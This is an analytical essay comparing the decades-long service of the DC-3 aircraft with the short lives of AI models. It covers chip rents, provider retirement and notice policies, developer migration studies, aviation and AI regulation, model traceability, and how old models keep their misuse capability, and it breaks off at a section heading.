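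Rents then rose in 2026, by 20% for the H100 and 15% for the older A100, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026). Ornn found that customers were renting 90% of the available A100s in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though the number on offer had grown. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes a contract for A100s that the chip-rental company CoreWeave disclosed in August. It runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Google's own chips may be lasting nearly as long. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said the company was still fully using some that were seven or eight years old.

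Nvidia and CoreWeave have an obvious interest in reassuring investors, and Fortune (2026) notes that worries about the life of CoreWeave's older chips had deterred some investors. But a signed contract is better evidence than a forecast. Together with Ornn's occupancy figures, it makes the claim that chips become worthless after three years now look wrong for the A100.

A chip shortage may explain much of this. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing for chips of every age in 2026. If manufacturers catch up with demand, rents for old chips could fall again, and a chip that earns less than its electricity costs is not worth running even if it were free. The DC-3 also benefited from a shortage of aircraft, but it went on earning money for decades after that shortage ended, and it is too early to know whether any AI chip will do the same.

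Long-lived chips make an old open-weight model cheap to keep, since $960 worth of V100s can run a Llama model from 2024. But they don't imply that models will last too, because the owner can also load a newer model that fits the same chips, and will usually have good reason to.

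## Who can take an old model out of service

Douglas would have gained from withdrawing the DC-3 after the war, because cheap surplus C-47s made it hard to sell its improved version, the Super DC-3. But the old aircraft belonged to airlines, air forces and freight companies, and Douglas could not take them back. When Boeing later ended its support for the DC-3, operators bought parts from a dealer in California and kept flying. Only aviation regulators could have grounded the fleet, and each could do so only in its own country.

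The provider of a hosted model can shut it down everywhere on a date it chooses, which Douglas could not do with the DC-3. A hosted model could therefore have a much shorter service life than the DC-3, even if some customers still found it as useful as ever.

### How long providers keep a model

Zhang and colleagues measured how fast old versions lose market share and collected the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral publish. Across 141 dated versions of text models, the median service life was 16 months. It was 18 months for OpenAI, 16 for Anthropic, 11 for Mistral and 10 for Google.

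Some of those versions were still in service in November 2026, so their total time in service is unknown. Leaving them out would make the median too low, because the longest-lived versions are the most likely to still be running. The study includes them by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each version for as long as it has been observed.

Suppose a provider has released ten versions and retires two of them at the age of 12 months, so 80% survive. Three others are still in service but only 13 months old, so they drop out of the calculation at that age, leaving five. If the provider retires two of those five at 16 months, 60% survive, and the estimated survival rate for all versions falls to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The median is therefore 16 months, the first age at which the estimate is below half. A simple average of the four retired versions would give 14 months.

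Providers usually withdraw a version long after most of its customers have left. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the median version fell to a tenth of its peak share after 5.5 months. The provider's final notice came a median of 11 months after release, when the version had 2.5% of its peak share left and had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue there. By shutdown, its share had fallen to about 1% of its peak.

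In a growing market, that 1% understates how many people a retirement affects. If the market triples every year, a version that has 1% of its peak share 14 months after the peak still earns nearly 4% of its peak revenue. But retirement usually comes after a model's heaviest use, and cuts off the long period of light use that would follow. The DC-3 has spent most of its ninety years in such a period.

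### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for image models and specialised variants, such as those tuned for coding. It may give as little as two weeks for previews, and it may move faster with any model if safety or compliance concerns require it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave each stable model an "earliest" shutdown date, about a year after its release, but no minimum notice period.

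The notice customers received in 2026 varied far more than these policies suggest. The Google dates in the table come from Google's release notes and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes them.

| Model | Notice given | End of service | Days of notice | Approximate age at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 | 40 months |
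| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | 17 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 0 | 2 months |

OpenAI shut down GPT-4 and many other models on 23 October 2026, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the email that announced this. OpenAI's aims were to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model.

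The shutdown also covered fine-tuned versions, which customers had trained further on their own examples. One developer in the thread objected that many people had spent disproportionate amounts of time on them. A customer who pays to fine-tune a hosted model can lose that work when the provider retires the original model, whereas a DC-3 owner who pays Basler for a conversion keeps the converted plane.

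The retirement of GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. On 14 October 2026 the company told developers it would shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their "mini" versions, three months later. Six months' notice would have kept them running until 14 April 2027. OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period in its list of retirements, and nothing in its policy suggests that these models count as specialised variants. A poster on the OpenAI Developer Forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". Unless OpenAI has a reason it has not published, the complaint is right. Even so, developers will have had GPT-4o for eleven months longer than ChatGPT users.

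Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but now gives little more. Each of its six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days' notice. Customers can plan better with the date before which Anthropic says it will not retire a model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, so a business that adopted the model on 1 December 2026 could count on just over eleven months. A model can stay active after that date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when its date passed in October 2026 and it was still active in early December.

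In 2026 Google began sending requests for some retired models to newer ones, at the newer model's price. A year earlier it had defined shutdown as turning a model off completely. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year, but eight weeks later it redirected that model's customers to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September it restricted the three Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said that the models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. It gave notice 45 days later that it would stop serving two of them.

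Shutting down an old version and silently redirecting its users to a new one both end its service. The news site Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that redirection is worse for customers, because they will see an error on the first day but may not notice a change of model. That is true for a business that has adjusted its program to one version's behavior, but for a simple chatbot, a slightly different answer is usually better than none.

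### What customers do when the date comes

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how programmers respond to retirements. He searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for changes that mentioned a retired model or feature together with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". He found 22,555 changes and could match 5,139 of them to an official retirement. To study timing, he used the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down.

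Two researchers then read a sample of 300 changes. Only 62% were real moves away from a retired model, and most of the rest merely updated a list or a document. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them, so the raw data overstated how often programmers switched in time. In that data, 72% of changes came after the shutdown date. Correcting for the false matches raises the estimate to 82%, plus or minus two or three points. The median change came 39 days after shutdown.

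Kim's 82% describes only programmers who switched late. He left out changes made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so he excluded everyone who had moved to a better model months earlier. He also missed programmers who left without mentioning the retired model. His figure is therefore consistent with the market data, in which nearly all of a version's share has gone before its provider announces the retirement.

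A late change does not always mean that something had broken. Of the real moves that came after a shutdown, the two researchers classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Most of the rest were tidying up. On these figures, about a third of all moves were late repairs. That is still many broken programs, but Kim goes too far in describing the 82% as changes made after the application had started failing.

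Some failures were hard to notice because a program that expects occasional errors may cover them with a standard reply. This had hidden the model's retirement in 8% of the real moves. One application for identifying dog breeds answered every failed request with "Golden Retriever".

### Whether longer notice helps

Customers moved earlier when they had more warning. Kim estimates that 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models came late, against 66% for OpenAI's, which usually had longer notice. He relates the odds of a late move, meaning the number of late moves for each punctual one, to the days of notice *n*. When notice changes from *n*₁ to *n*₂, the odds are multiplied by

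(*n*₂/*n*₁)^(−1.36)

If 89% of moves are late with 60 days' notice, there are about 8.1 late moves for each one on time. Doubling the notice to 120 days multiplies that ratio by 0.39, to 3.2, which means 76% of moves are late. With 180 days' notice, 64% are late.

The individual retirements loosely fit this pattern. OpenAI gave a full year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% of moves were late, by far the best result. But the API was a set of tools for building chatbots, and programmers had to rewrite their code to replace it, which may have made them plan ahead. With about six months' notice, late moves ranged from 59% for a preview of GPT-4 Turbo to 97% for an early GPT-4 that could read images. With about two months' notice, the range for Anthropic's models was 79% to 97%. Across 13 retirements, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong between notice and lateness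 about 6% of the time. Longer notice probably helps, but the evidence that six months is better than two is weak.

Most programmers could have changed models quickly. The median program that only sent prompts to a model needed six new lines of code, though programs built on fine-tuned models needed nearly 700. In 94% of cases the model's name was written into the program itself, where it is easy to overlook. Few programmers seem to have tested the replacement, since only 4.5% of their messages mentioned evaluation. The business in the earlier example put off changing models because the test would cost $4,000. Many of these programmers apparently also put off the change, and then made it without testing.

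Kim found 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements. They were late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, although they fixed the problem sooner after later ones.

Providers lose few customers by retiring models. Of the programmers who named their new model, only 8% had changed provider, and another 16% had added a second. Developers on OpenAI's forum threatened to leave for Mistral or for open-weight models, and some no doubt did, but the typical customer takes the replacement. An airline that wanted a DC-3 operator's business in 1950 had to offer something better than the DC-3, whereas a provider can end an old model and expect to keep most of the customers who still use it. This removes one reason it might have had to keep old models running.

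### Buying more time

A customer can sometimes use a hosted model after its official retirement. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity (servers reserved for them) through its sales staff. It doesn't publish a price or say which models qualify.

Reserved servers cost the same whether they are busy or idle. If a model needed eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, renting them at the December 2025 rate of about $2.50 an hour each would cost some $14,600 a month, before any charge from OpenAI. The smallest business in the earlier example spent only $100 a month. Low use favoured keeping an old aircraft, but only a heavy user could afford to keep an old model this way, and heavy users usually gain the most from moving to a newer one. The most likely buyer is a large organisation that would find a change unusually expensive or slow, and it would still need OpenAI's consent.

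Other customers may gain time by buying from a different seller. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own service and to Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Claude services on Google Cloud set their own. Zhang and colleagues report that Microsoft normally retires a model version on its cloud 18 months after launch. Under that rule, GPT-5 mini, launched in August 2025, would stay available there until February 2027, two months longer than from OpenAI.

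A different seller may also stop offering a model sooner. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer on Google's forum pointed out that one of the company's platforms listed no shutdown date for that model while another listed 20 October 2026. The cloud company DigitalOcean normally gives only 14 days' notice before it withdraws a model. These differences of weeks or months matter to a business that is switching models, but they could not give a hosted model a service life as long as the DC-3's.

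### Keeping the weights without running them

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. It says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that customers who value a retired model have to switch, that researchers can no longer compare it with later ones, and that retirement carries risks for safety and for the models' welfare. It says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

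Preservation does not extend a model's service life, because nobody outside Anthropic can use the stored file. A preserved model is like an aircraft in a museum, except that the aircraft deteriorates and may need years of work before it can fly again. Stored weights do not change, so with suitable computers and software, Anthropic could return a preserved model to service much more easily than a museum could restore a DC-3.

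The commitment therefore means that a retired model could be brought back, which deletion would make impossible. OpenAI was able to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 because it still had the model. But Anthropic has set no date for reopening its old models, and its customers have no part in the decision. So far, the commitment has done nothing for the people who were using those models.

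### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that regrets releasing an open-weight model can delete its own download page, stop fixing faults and refuse to release the next version's weights, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If a cloud company such as DigitalOcean stops serving the model, a customer can look for another host or run the model privately. In September 2026, people on OpenAI's forum were discussing a request for the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting the model down. Having the weights would have let them keep running the model themselves, just as small airlines that bought surplus C-47s could keep flying them.

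The company behind a hosted model can retire it on its own. Owners of an open-weight model each decide separately, as owners of the DC-3 do, and the model stays in service as long as one of them keeps it running. Open weights do not guarantee a long life, though, because someone still has to supply the computers, keep the software working and want the results.

Nobody publishes a full count, by age, of the open-weight models that people run on their own machines, so we don't know how much this difference matters. Coert Munk and two helpers could count the world's flying DC-3s because every aircraft has a registration and many broadcast their position. A copy of a model has neither, and it may run on a phone with no signal, like the model that diagnoses cassava leaves in East Africa. Hugging Face's download counts and OpenRouter's figures can't replace a full count.

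If owners replaced their models as quickly as OpenRouter's customers do, obsolescence would be enough to explain the short lives of hosted models, and the providers' ability to withdraw them would matter little. If many owners were still running text generators from 2023, the 16-month median would mainly reflect the providers' decisions. The result would need careful interpretation, because people who want to keep a model for years are more likely to choose one they can download. The count would also have to separate text generators from small models for narrow jobs, such as BERT and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which have clearly lasted.

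## Who checks an old aircraft and an old model

Aviation authorities use national aircraft registers to identify who is responsible for each DC-3, and the owner must meet their requirements for as long as the aircraft flies. Some laws now place comparable duties on AI developers, but these laws treat old models unevenly. Outsiders also cannot be sure that the model a company is running is the one it tested.

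### How regulators keep track of a DC-3

A regulator examines a new type of aircraft and, if it meets the rules in force at the time, issues a type certificate, which records the approved design and its limits. The owner of each aircraft then registers it and obtains a certificate of airworthiness, which is valid only while the aircraft matches the approved design and the owner maintains it properly. A company that wants to sell seats also needs an operator's certificate.

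An aircraft is inspected at set intervals, and a licensed engineer must sign for the work before it flies again. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 8/2008* (2008), which set common rules for commercial flights, required an airline to appoint a quality manager whom the regulator accepted. The airline also had to agree a list of equipment that could be out of order on a flight, and run a scheme for staff to report incidents anonymously.

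If a fault on one aircraft could affect others of its type, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner to inspect or repair the same part. The FAA issued one for the DC-3's wing joint. Regulators call the whole system continuing airworthiness, and it covers aircraft of any age.

Regulators can even require more of an aircraft as it gets older. The Melbourne DC-3 was built in 1945 and served the Royal Australian Air Force until the 1970s. When the Australian regulator certified the aircraft for civil use in 1990, it approved a flight manual based on one that Trans-Australia Airlines had used in New Guinea. According to Flight Safety Australia, the manual was about as detailed as one for a light twin-engined aircraft. In the early 2000s the regulator told the operator that an airliner needed an airline-standard manual. The operator eventually found one in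 the United States, which an insurance company had compiled from the practices of about four American airlines in the 1950s. It contained the necessary performance figures, though in somewhat unfamiliar terms. The aircraft now has equipment that warns its pilots of high ground and other traffic.

By the time of that search, Boeing had ended its support for the DC-3. A manufacturer normally collects defect reports, works out repairs and keeps the manuals up to date. Without that support, the regulator could insist on a better manual but had nobody to order it from. The shortage of engineers with DC-3 experience is a similar problem, because the quality of an inspection depends on the person who carries it out.

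### American rules for types approved before July 1942

An aircraft can be kept in its approved condition without meeting the standard for a new one. When lawmakers tighten the rules for new products, they often exempt those already in use, which is called grandfathering. The DC-3 has benefited from this, though less than people sometimes suppose.

In the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, *§ 121.157 Aircraft certification and equipment requirements* sets separate rules for aircraft types approved before 1 July 1942. Airlines can generally use types approved from that date on only if regulators approved them in the transport category, the standard for large airliners. The DC-3's type certificate dates from the 1930s, so its operators can instead follow a separate set of performance limits for large aircraft outside that category. They can also show that all their aircraft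 of that type meet either an older code, as it stood on 31 January 1965, or the performance sections of the modern one.

Operators who choose the separate limits avoid one standard, but eCFR's *§ 121.173 General* requires them to use only approved performance data. Types such as the DC-3, which regulators approved under the codes in force before November 1946, must also meet a list of special airworthiness requirements, mostly about fire.

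The rules were stricter for another surplus transport, the larger Curtiss C-46. To carry passengers, a C-46 has to meet either the transport category rules or most of a 1950 code. A C-46 freighter outside the transport category may weigh no more than 48,000 pounds, and each engine must have at least 25 gallons of oil before every flight. These differences probably helped the DC-3 a little, although the C-46 was also more expensive to run.

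Regulators treat an aircraft according to when they approved its type, not when it was built. An aircraft built years later to an old type certificate therefore gets the same treatment as the first one.

### The last passengers from Coventry

European regulators went further on 16 July 2008, when new rules applied common equipment standards to aircraft with more than 19 seats, according to FlightGlobal. Until then, British DC-3s on pleasure flights had been exempt from about a dozen requirements, including those for weather radar, a cockpit voice recorder and emergency lighting.

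Air Atlantique, based at Coventry, flew DC-3s with 36 seats. Removing seats would not have exempted them from the rules, which were based on the approved number of seats rather than the number installed. The aircraft would also have needed escape slides, because their emergency exit sills were a few centimetres above the 1.83-metre limit. Mike Collett, who ran the company's historic fleet, said he would not pay for the changes if they cost half a million pounds per aircraft.

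He had a reasonable case. His DC-3s flew 150 hours a year, so £500,000 spread over ten years would have come to £333 for each hour of flying. The same work on an airliner flying 3,000 hours a year would have cost £17 an hour. The cost of meeting a new standard, like the capital cost of a new aircraft, falls most heavily on an owner who flies very little.

AIN's *Bureaucracy ends DC-3's career* (2008) reported that the rules had effectively stopped the DC-3 from carrying fare-paying passengers. They did so at Air Atlantique, but not throughout Europe. The Birmingham Post reported that Air Atlantique's farewell tour carried over 9,000 people and ended with its last 12 flights from Coventry, which carried more than 400. Kightly's *Dutch Call Time on DC-3 Pleasure Flying* reports that a Dutch association continued to offer paid passenger flights until 2024.

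The rules let a government approve an exception if the operator could achieve an equivalent level of safety by other means. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority offered to take Air Atlantique's case to the European Commission if the company could make one, and Collett thought his chances were even. Philip Bradbourn, a British member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in a written question, *Douglas DC3 aircraft ban* (Bradbourn, 2008), whether anyone had assessed the risk of the DC-3 in particular. He pointed out that these aircraft were not used in ordinary commercial aviation. His question about risk was fair, because the cost of complying does not show how dangerous the flights were.

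The same aircraft could still carry freight with relatively few changes, and the rules did not cover flights to drop parachutists. The rules were strictest for flights carrying passengers who had bought a ticket and knew little about the aircraft, which seems sensible. An owner could also respond by moving a DC-3 into work with fewer requirements.

### The Laser Aéreo crash

Strict rules do not protect people if an operator neglects them. On 9 March 2019, a DC-3 of the Colombian company Laser Aéreo was flying from San José del Guaviare to Villavicencio when its left engine failed at 8,500 feet. The crew could not feather the propeller, which means turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The aircraft lost speed and height, stalled during an attempted emergency landing and crashed in a palm plantation. All 14 people on board died.

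Colombia's investigators found that the engine's lubrication system had been leaking oil, but could not determine where the leak began. They criticised repairs to the line supplying oil pressure to feather the propeller, and found no record of the engine's last 50-hour service. The company had no procedure to help a crew choose where to land after a critical failure, and its safety management had not detected the maintenance errors. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives gives these findings in English.

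Miami Valley Aviation's pilots expected an engine shutdown about every 500 hours, and a DC-3 can normally continue on the other engine. But it can do so only if the pilots can feather the failed engine's propeller, so one neglected oil line can make a routine failure fatal. The aircraft had flown 23,000 hours, about a quarter as many as The Henry Ford's DC-3, and the investigators did not list its age among the causes.

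As old aircraft become cheaper, they tend to pass to owners with less money, who may be less able to maintain them and harder for regulators to watch. The crash fits that idea but cannot prove it. Laser Aéreo had a maintenance programme, though, and the investigators could identify the missing service because the rules required a record of it. Finding out whether DC-3s generally end up under weaker supervision would require comparing inspections of their operators with inspections of companies flying newer aircraft in the same regions.

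News of the findings also spread slowly. AeroInside's *Laser Colombia DC3 near Villavicencio on Mar 9th 2019, engine failure* records that the site learned only in January 2021 that the final report was out. The investigators had published the report only in Spanish. A DC-3 operator in Canada or Australia had good reason to read it but might easily have missed it.

### The same steps for a model

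An old AI model has no type certificate or register of copies, and the answers to the same practical questions depend mainly on who holds the weights.

| | DC-3 | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a record of it? | The national regulator | The provider | Often only the person running it |
| Who monitors it? | The operator, under inspection | The provider and business customers | Whoever runs it, if anyone |
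| Who can make sure that a flaw is fixed? | The regulator, for every aircraft on its register | The provider, for every customer | Each user, for one copy |
| Who hears about a fault? | The regulator, then the owners | Whoever the law or the provider decides | People who follow the news about the model |

A hosted model is in one respect easier to look after than an aircraft fleet, because the provider can correct it for everyone in an afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a better version, and hope people install it.

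A model's weights do not wear out, so an inspector would find no deterioration in them, but the software around them can change. A provider may alter the filters that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, or the program that decides which model answers. People may also discover weaknesses in an old model that were there from the start. An AI equivalent of continuing airworthiness would have to cover both the software changes and the newly discovered weaknesses.

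### Old systems and old models under European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has fairly similar rules for high-risk AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications, not just the model inside it. The supplier must monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and generally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days. Businesses that use the system must monitor how it performs and tell the supplier about problems. The supplier must also keep the technical documents for ten years after putting the system on the market, even if it stops selling the system sooner.

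These duties have not yet begun. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them. According to the European Parliament, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

Under Article 111 of the Act, most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The Act's prohibitions apply to every system, regardless of age.

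The amendment also settled that if a supplier lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the starting date, other units of the same type and model are exempt too, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The exemption applies to the design rather than the individual machine, as it does for American aircraft certificated before July 1942. A company could sell an exempt hiring system to a new customer in 2029, provided that it had not significantly changed the design.

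Article 111 gives older general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, a deadline instead of a permanent exemption. Developers that released such models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All must document their models, though the requirements are somewhat lighter for open-weight ones. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents.

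Many hosted models will be retired before that deadline. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months, so a typical version released on 1 August 2025 would be retired by December 2026, eight months before its developer had to comply. OpenAI will shut down the last dated versions of GPT-4o more than six months before the deadline. The Act may apply to an old open-weight model, but mainly through obligations on the company that released it, which may not know who is still running it.

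A model does not drop out of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules just because better ones appear. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that threshold does not rise automatically as leading models use more. The European Commission can change the threshold and can reconsider models it has designated individually. The duties can therefore end for a model that has fallen far behind, but only if someone decides they should.

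A small exemption also covers systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video. If they were on the market before 2 August 2026, their suppliers get extra time to label the output as artificial. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that this does not delay other transparency duties, such as those on people who use AI to make deepfakes.

### What California and New York require after release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version of one. Afterwards, it must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.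 Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also review their published safety plans every year.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Both laws define a "frontier" model by a fixed threshold of computing, not by how capable it is compared with other models. The duty to report incidents therefore continues after more capable models appear, and neither law sets an age at which it ends. Retirement does not clearly end it either. California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident if it leads to death or injury, and a thief could steal the stored weights of a retired model as well as those of a current one.

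Another reason older models often fall outside these laws is that they were trained with too little computing power. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 at about a fifth of California's threshold. The laws also focus on very severe harm, so a business that relies on an old model to answer customers would learn nothing from them about an ordinary fault that makes its answers wrong.

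### Tracing a model to its safety tests

An aircraft inspector can compare the serial number on an airframe with its logbook. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether an outsider can do anything similar with an AI model. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that run models from several developers. A silent update is a change that materially affects how a system behaves and that the provider does not disclose.

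One of the researchers used public documents and ordinary customer access to score the companies on 29 questions, such as whether a provider identifies its versions, records changes and has a policy on retirement. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. The two researchers also looked up versions of some web pages up to a year old in the Internet Archive.

| Provider | Points | Share of the points available |
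|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The average score was 16.4 points. The ranking is tentative because no second person scored the companies independently. OpenAI has the most points, but Cohere has a slightly larger share of its available points because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. Meta's low score may be partly due to restricted access to its service during the study.

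Abraham and Bucknall could not trace the current model of any of the nine providers all the way back to its published safety tests. They looked for a precise name for the version tested, continued access to that version, and enough detail to repeat the tests. They also looked for a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one the provider had tested, but found none at any provider.

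OpenAI published extensive test results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its customers could select a dated version called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The test report does not connect these names, so a customer cannot tell which results apply to the dated version. Anthropic came closest to making that connection. It reported testing the final, released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions. Customers still had to trust Anthropic that this was the model on its servers.

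A name can also stay in use after the model it first referred to is replaced. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A business that never changed its program would have used a series of different models, and safety tests of the first would have been little evidence of the last one's safety.

Outside checks end sooner for retired models than for old aircraft, because outsiders can't repeat a model's tests once nobody serves that version. Sometimes another company continues to offer it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Amazon also kept an old Cohere model for about eleven months after Cohere dropped it. The study does not establish whether anyone was still monitoring those models for faults.

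Providers could make tracing easier. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that the model hasn't changed. Outside testers also face a legal obstacle, because six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or might be read as forbidding it.

The study covers only what outsiders can see. A provider may keep excellent internal records, and a regulator that could demand them might be able to match a model to its tests. Aviation inspectors rely on the same kind of access. But someone choosing an old model today has neither the records nor an inspector's report.

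### Whether to exempt old models

Strict requirements for old models could cost a great deal and achieve little. If every user had to pay for new safety tests each year, the largest companies would barely notice the expense, but a business spending $100 a month on an old model could not justify a $4,000 test. It would have the same complaint as Air Atlantique, even if it used the model only for low-risk work such as filing invoices.

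Exemptions also give owners a reason to avoid improvements, because making them can end the exemption. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sells an exempt hiring system, that complying with the high-risk rules would cost it €50,000 a year, and that a better model would be worth €20,000 a year to it. If changing the model counted as a significant change in design, the company would be better off keeping the old one. The people whose job applications the system sorts would have no say in that decision.

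That incentive is weaker for systems built on hosted models, because the provider will probably withdraw the model within a couple of years and replacing it could end the exemption. A company that wanted to stay exempt would be safer with an open-weight model, which it could keep unchanged. The European exemption may therefore favour the old models that are hardest for anyone else to monitor or correct.

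Aviation regulators often adapted their rules for old aircraft instead of requiring full compliance or none. The United States gave old types different performance limits, and the European rules allowed other ways of reaching the same level of safety. The least burdensome duties to extend to old AI systems would be to record which version is running and to pass on reports of faults. Neither requires a small user to repeat a developer's tests.

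Abraham and Bucknall propose that changes to an AI system should trigger duties for its provider. The provider would have to re-evaluate the system after a large change in its abilities, update its documents if its behaviour drifted, and disclose changes to parts such as filters and standing instructions. A small business running an unchanged old model would have nothing to do, which is an advantage. But the plan would not require anyone to act on a fault discovered years later in an unchanged model. Airworthiness directives exist largely to deal with such faults in aircraft. The FAA could order repairs to the DC-3's wing joint because it knew which aircraft had the joint and who owned them.

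## Whether an outclassed model can still do harm

A DC-3 that loses an engine on take-off is as dangerous to its passengers as it was in 1936, however safe newer airliners are. Some of the harm an old AI model can do is similar. Its bad medical advice can hurt a patient even if a newer model would have got the answer right. Other harm depends on how well the target is defended, so a model that helps a thief break into computers becomes less dangerous when owners protect their computers better.

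A model's absolute capability, meaning what it can do, stays fixed as long as its weights do. Its relative capability, meaning how it compares with the tools of the people trying to stop it, falls as those tools improve. An old model is mainly a worry where its absolute capability is enough to do damage.

### Abilities that do not fade

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few largest models, but one that fears a novice could engineer smallpox has to consider every model that could help, including old ones.

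In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Making a weapon takes much more than good answers on a test, but anyone who keeps a copy of the model will still be able to get those answers in 2035.

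People can also get more out of old weights than they could at release. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it made from the same base model as June's GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from further training. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* describes how Niels Provos used less capable Anthropic models, connected to the right tools, to reproduce findings from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. An old model's score on release day may therefore understate what somebody can do with it later.

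### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the leading hosted models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

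The gap may have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. In general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public tests may therefore overstate the ability of open-weight models.

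How GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends on the test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached CyberGym's maximum possible score, so the test can no longer separate them well. On ExploitBench, a harder test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

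### Whether the delay gives defenders enough time

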